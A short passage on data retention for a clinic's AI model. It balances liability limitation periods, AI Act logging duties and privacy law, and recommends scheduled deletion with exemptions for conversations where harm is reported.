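Deciding how long to keep conversations is the most awkward part. The clinic planned to delete most of them after four months, but under the directive an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the assistant became a high-risk system under the AI Act, the clinic would also have to keep the assistant's automatic logs for at least six months, although the Act doesn't clearly require those logs to include the full text. But privacy law doesn't let the clinic store every patient's questions for years in case one of them sues. Deleting text on a schedule fixed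 in advance is much easier to defend than deleting it after a complaint. The clinic should therefore exempt a conversation from deletion as soon as anyone reports harm, and keep the versions of the policy, prompt and model that produced it.
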